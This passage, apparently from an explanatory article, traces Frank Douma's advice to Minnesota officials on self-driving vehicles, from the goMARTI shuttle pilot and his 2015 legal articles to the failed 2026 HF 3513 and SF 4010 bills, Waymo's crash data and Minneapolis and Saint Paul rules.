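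The operators also loaded and secured wheelchair passengers, because no self-driving vehicle could do so without help, according to MnDOT. Even if better software made the van fully driverless, passengers who need the ramp would still need a paid attendant, so most of the savings would come from those who can board by themselves. Until someone automates the ramp and straps, this weakens Douma's access argument for the people with the strongest claim to the service.

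It is also hard to credit automation with the benefits that riders described, because a human driver could also have provided a free van that came within about nine minutes and stopped near the door. MnDOT had set out mainly to test self-driving technology, but in its report it named on-demand transit as the most successful part of the project. When goMARTI expanded to Cohasset, Deer River and Ball Club in September 2025, it added three human-driven vehicles, two of them with wheelchair access, according to KAXE's *Grand Rapids autonomous transit expanding to nearby cities, tribal stops* (2025).

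Some residents questioned the use of taxpayers' money for free rides, which surprised the project team. The final report recommends better communication in response, but that is not an adequate answer. The next phase has about $12 million for three years, much of it from the Federal Highway Administration. At the 2024 level of ridership, that would be nearly $350 a ride. The expanded service should carry more people, and some of the money pays for research, but even tripling ridership would leave the cost above $100 a ride. The pilot did not include the fairest comparison, which would be an ordinary on-demand van covering the same town and hours.

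A later Star Tribune column reported a total of more than 33,000 rides. The new funding covers 2026 and should last until about 2028. Rides remain free, and one of the project's tasks in this phase is to find a way to pay for them after the grant ends.

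## Advice to Minnesota lawmakers on self-driving vehicles

Douma has advised Minnesota officials on self-driving vehicles for more than a decade, but the state has never passed a general law on them. He started in 2014 with a white paper on the state of the technology and what it meant for Minnesota policy. On October 31, 2014, SLPP and the Center for Transportation Studies held a symposium on the legal questions at the Humphrey School. In 2015, the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology published two articles he co-wrote.

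*Self-Driving Vehicles and Policy Implications*, by Lari, Douma and Onyiah, cited estimates that driverless cars would be available to a limited extent by 2020 and to the wider public by 2040. The first date was about right, as Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

### Statutes that assumed a human driver

The other article, *The SDVs Are Coming!* (Peck, Fatehi and colleagues, 2015), examines whether Minnesota's traffic code allowed a self-driving car to use the state's roads. Douma was the third of its four authors.

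Several parts of the code were written assuming a human driver. One section applied the traffic rules to any person who "drives, operates, or is in physical control of" a vehicle. Another defined a driver as a person who drives or has "actual physical control". A third required every driver to stay aware of hazards and use due care.

The authors still thought self-driving cars were arguably legal, because no statute banned them. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, had already argued this for the country as a whole. In their view, a person who watches the road and can take over has physical control even while the computer steers. They also cited a definition of operating a vehicle that includes any use of a mechanical or electrical device to set it in motion, so pressing a button to start the trip would count. Douma's 2012 article had treated broad readings of "operate" as a danger to passive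 riders, but here a broad reading supported the argument that the cars were legal.

This reasoning doesn't work as well for a car with nobody watching the road. The authors said legislators might need to remove the requirement of a human, or of physical control, from the definition of a driver. They pointed to Florida, where the operator is whoever engages the self-driving system, even from outside the car. If a woman in Duluth sent her empty car to collect her son, she would be its operator under Florida's wording, and the police would know whom to ticket. A 2019 Minnesota bill on testing also counted the person who engages the system as an operator, but it did not become law.

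Their answer on due care is less convincing. They relied on Google's report of more than 700,000 miles without an accident, nearly all in places without snow. Even a perfect record would show only that the computer drives carefully, but the statute requires a person to stay aware of the road.

Peck and colleagues thought California's detailed rules were probably the best model for a comprehensive law, but that simple amendments might be enough for Minnesota. They feared that if every state wrote its own rules, manufacturers would have to build dozens of versions of the same car. They also saw a business opportunity in Minnesota's winters, since companies would need somewhere to test cars on snow and ice. They warned that limits on when or where the cars could run might prevent such tests.

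They wanted the car's human owner to keep ultimate legal and financial responsibility, because special liability standards for self-driving cars could raise costs for drivers. This is hard to reconcile with the 2012 article's prediction that people hurt by a malfunction would sue the manufacturer. The approach also suits a family car better than a robotaxi, which has no human owner. They played down computer security risks, arguing that attackers mostly wanted to gather information, not cause crashes. But that information could include records of people's trips, the kind of data Douma's privacy articles had been about.

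Legislators had shown only brief interest by then. In 2013, an amended version of Representative Ron Erhardt's transportation bill would have required the state's transportation commissioner to draft a law on autonomous vehicles by January 2014. Erhardt then removed the provision with a "delete everything" amendment.

### Advising the state in person

On March 7, 2018, Governor Dayton formed a 15-member advisory council and asked it for recommendations by December on traffic rules, privacy and other matters, according to Transport Topics' *Minnesota Speeds Up Planning for Self-Driving Cars*. Douma served that year as liaison to one of its subcommittees. Governor Tim Walz assembled a new council in 2019, and its members were still studying other states' policies when Waymo began testing in Minnesota in late 2025, MPR News (2025) reported.

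Douma testified to the Minnesota Senate in 2019. From 2020 to 2023, he co-chaired a committee of the state's alliance on connected and automated vehicles (CAV). The state uses this term for vehicles that drive themselves, exchange data with other vehicles or the road, or both.

Douma opened his 2021 presentation to the House transportation committee, *Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAV's)*, with road deaths. Minnesota had an estimated 395 in 2020, up from 364 in 2019, and he told the committee that human error caused more than 90 percent of crashes. That figure is a poor guide to how many crashes automation would prevent, because a driver's mistake is often only one of several causes and computers also make mistakes.

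In his slides, Douma also predicted that people's first meaningful encounter with a self-driving vehicle would not be in their own garage. This has held up well, since companies run driverless cars as taxis and shoppers still cannot buy one. He hoped the vehicles would provide better and cheaper transportation for people with few options and relieve driver shortages, especially outside the Twin Cities. He called private companies "a new and necessary partner". He gave legislators reasons to act, but his slides did not propose wording for a statute.

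### A review of 34 states' laws

Douma then led a review for MnDOT of what Minnesota's law was missing. *Gaps and Opportunities in Minnesota Law for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, from the University of Minnesota's Center for Transportation Studies, describes how little law the state had on these vehicles. The legislature had passed only a statute that lets trucks "platoon" on state highways with a permit. Platooning trucks follow one another closely while a wireless link coordinates their speed and braking. Governors' executive orders in 2018 and 2019 allowed testing and demonstrations. But an executive order can't change the statutory definition of a driver, and a later governor can withdraw it, so a company planning a permanent service has little to rely on.

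By the end of 2025, the researchers had summarized the self-driving vehicle laws of the 34 states that had them, identified two sets of model legislation and sent MnDOT a list of ways to update Minnesota's law. Model legislation is a ready-made bill that any state can adopt. In the March 2026 MPR News radio interview *What's the future of Waymo in Minnesota?*, Douma said that the industry had offered one model and that the other came from lawyers, law professors and engineers who thought they could be "a little more independent".

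He named neither, but the independent model is probably the Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act, completed in 2019 by the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers that drafts bills for the states. Under that act, a company must declare itself the "automated driving provider" and then counts as the driver whenever the system is on.

Minnesota Republicans proposed a different rule, which Representative Brad Tabke, a Democrat who co-chairs the House transportation committee, called "straight-up industry language". An April amendment in the Minnesota Senate (2026) closely follows the same framework. If no human driver is present, the driving system counts as a licensed driver, but police can ticket the company that holds the state's authorization.

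A speeding ticket would work much the same way whether the law treated a company or its software as the driver, because a company would pay it. The choice matters more after a crash. If the company is the driver, an injured cyclist can argue that it broke a driver's ordinary duty of care. If the software is the driver, she can't sue the driver and may have to prove that the product was defective, which usually takes expensive expert witnesses.

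### Douma's views in March 2026

MPR News interviewed Douma the day before House and Senate committees were due to discuss self-driving vehicles. Asked where lawmakers should begin, he pointed to the advisory council's recommendations. They include the definitions of "person" and "driver", which affect insurance and liability, and the division of powers between the state and local governments. He also mentioned privacy, because a taxi company knows where and when each passenger's trip begins and ends.

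Douma thought that a state's bargaining power depended largely on its size. California could be very strict because it has so many drivers and the companies have their headquarters there. Smaller states had been more lenient because they were afraid of missing out. Minnesota lacks California's leverage, but it has experience setting terms for Uber and Lyft so that their drivers can make a decent living. He suggested that the state could include those drivers' interests in its law on self-driving vehicles and create "a level playing field", but he did not say how. A legislature could, for example, charge robotaxis a fee or pay for retraining. Equal rules alone would not save drivers' jobs if robotaxis are cheaper to run.

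Douma offered people uneasy about an empty driver's seat a comparison with airliners, whose pilots are "really only engaged during takeoff and landing". The comparison does little to support driverless taxis, because airlines keep pilots on board for the whole flight. Some Minnesota legislators wanted robotaxis to keep a human driver on board too.

Douma expected adoption to be gradual. He said driverless cars in California and Texas were so far just another kind of taxi service. He also quoted Smith's remark that self-driving vehicles have been 20 years away for the last 80 years. Douma said Smith was at the University of North Carolina, but Smith is at the University of South Carolina, according to PAVE's *Profile*.

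### Are they ten times safer?

Douma also told MPR that "the projection is that it will be an order of magnitude safer", which would mean one crash for every ten by human drivers over the same distance. He said insurers might then offer cheaper rates for self-driving cars, but added that he had not yet seen such rates.

Waymo's own figures meet that standard for the worst crashes. Waymo reported that through December 2025, its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human operator and had 92 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers, according to KAXE's *Self-driving car regulations stall in Minnesota House committee* (2026).

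The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, found a smaller advantage when it also counted less serious crashes. That July, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reported the institute's finding that Waymo's cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The researchers used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, discarding hundreds of duplicates and about a quarter of the reported crashes. They then used the descriptions to judge which crashes a person would typically report to the police, and counted only those.

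On this evidence, the cars are much safer than human drivers, but they are ten times safer only for severe crashes and by the company's own count. The evidence covers only Waymo, because its competitors do not disclose their driverless mileage. None of the four cities has a winter like Minnesota's. Crash counts also miss dangerous behavior that hurts nobody. In early 2026, federal investigators were looking into repeated cases of Waymo cars passing school buses that had their stop signals on.

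### The 2026 bills

Waymo announced in November 2025 that it would test its self-driving cars in Minnesota, and it has since driven them around the Twin Cities with people behind the wheel. In February 2026, Representative Jon Koznick, a Republican, introduced HF 3513, which would allow self-driving cars to operate without a person behind the wheel. The Senate version of the bill was SF 4010.

Companies would need MnDOT's authorization to operate a car with nobody at the wheel, and *Bill Summary H.F. 3513* (Burress, 2026) sets out the main conditions. The car would have to be able to obey traffic law and, if its system failed, reduce the risk of a crash, for instance by pulling over. The company would need a plan for police and firefighters dealing with the car, and at least $1 million in liability coverage per crash. Cities and counties could not add requirements or charge for permits.

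The similar April amendment in the Senate would have given MnDOT little discretion. The company would certify that its cars met the conditions, and MnDOT would have 30 days to check that the application was complete and accurate. If it was, MnDOT would have to approve it.

The House transportation committee heard from 18 people on March 4. Advocates for disabled people said the cars could spare them the discrimination they had faced from rideshare drivers, and some who had ridden in a Waymo elsewhere said they felt safer, according to Minnesota House's *Minnesota's move to autonomous vehicles stalls in transportation committee* (2026). The head of SouthWest Transit, a suburban bus agency, also spoke for the bill. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, argued in *Minnesota House File 3513 strikes an appropriate balance on autonomous vehicle regulation* (2026) that the bill's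 definitions followed the international standard and that its crash reporting rules did not duplicate federal ones. The foundation made the same case for SF 4010 in the Senate.

Several organizations objected to the limits on local control. Rideshare drivers told the committee that a driverless car could not help a passenger in an emergency and was unproven in Minnesota's cold and snow. According to Mass Transit's *Bill to smooth arrival of Waymo, other self-driving vehicles*, Republicans frustrated one of the bill's Democratic cosponsors by voting down Democratic amendments, including one that would have required operators to offer wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The critics were right on that point, because without such a rule wheelchair users could have missed the benefits that the bill's supporters promised to disabled people.

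Koznick's motion to approve the bill failed on a party-line vote. Republicans and Democrats held equal numbers of seats in the House, so neither party could pass a bill alone. Later in March, a rival bill from Representative Samantha Sencer-Mura, a Democrat, failed on a 7–7 vote. It would have set up an advisory board and a permit process, and required a human operator in each vehicle while the state worked out its policy. A Republican colleague said its conditions would keep the vehicles out of Minnesota for good.

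Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4010* (2026) lists no action on the Senate bill after its referral to the Transportation Committee on March 2, though the committee heard it on March 18. Our Streets' *The update on connected and automated vehicles at the Minnesota Legislature* (2026) gives a critic's account of that hearing. The group, which campaigns against putting cars ahead of people, said that Waymo's lobbyists had led the work on HF 3513.

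The committee advanced a stricter bill, *SF 4618* (2026), on April 7. It would have required $10 million in coverage for a driverless car and independent proof that the car could handle snowpack, black ice and road salt. It would have barred the state from issuing permits until the state finished a study. It would also have exempted wheelchair-accessible robotaxis from registration tax, an incentive much like the one Douma and his co-authors proposed in 2017.

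None of these bills became law. CBS News' *Waymo's future in Twin Cities uncertain* (2026) reported that Tabke said the two parties had been "really close" at the end of the session, and that a Waymo official said the company had always expected "an uphill battle". Tabke also said that existing law did not allow driverless cars, whereas Douma and his co-authors had thought in 2015 that it arguably did. Douma endorsed neither HF 3513 nor SF 4010 in his radio interview.

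### Rules from the cities

Minneapolis City Council members then proposed that each driverless taxi carry a human "safety monitor" earning at least the minimum wage, according to *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026). Seven of the 13 members voted for an ordinance requiring monitors, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, and the council scheduled an override vote for October 15. Like the attendants in the shuttle trials, a monitor could help passengers but would cancel most of the savings from automation.

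Saint Paul's council chose to study the subject first. On October 14 it asked the city's planning commission to consult disability advocates, rideshare drivers and others, and to suggest rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protections, according to MPR News' *St. Paul council members join Minneapolis* (2026). HF 3513 would have barred cities from making such rules, so the question Douma had raised in March about the division of powers was still open.

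In November, Democrats won a 77–57 majority in the House and full control of the legislature. They will no longer need Republican votes to pass a bill with the safety and labor conditions that divided the parties in 2026.
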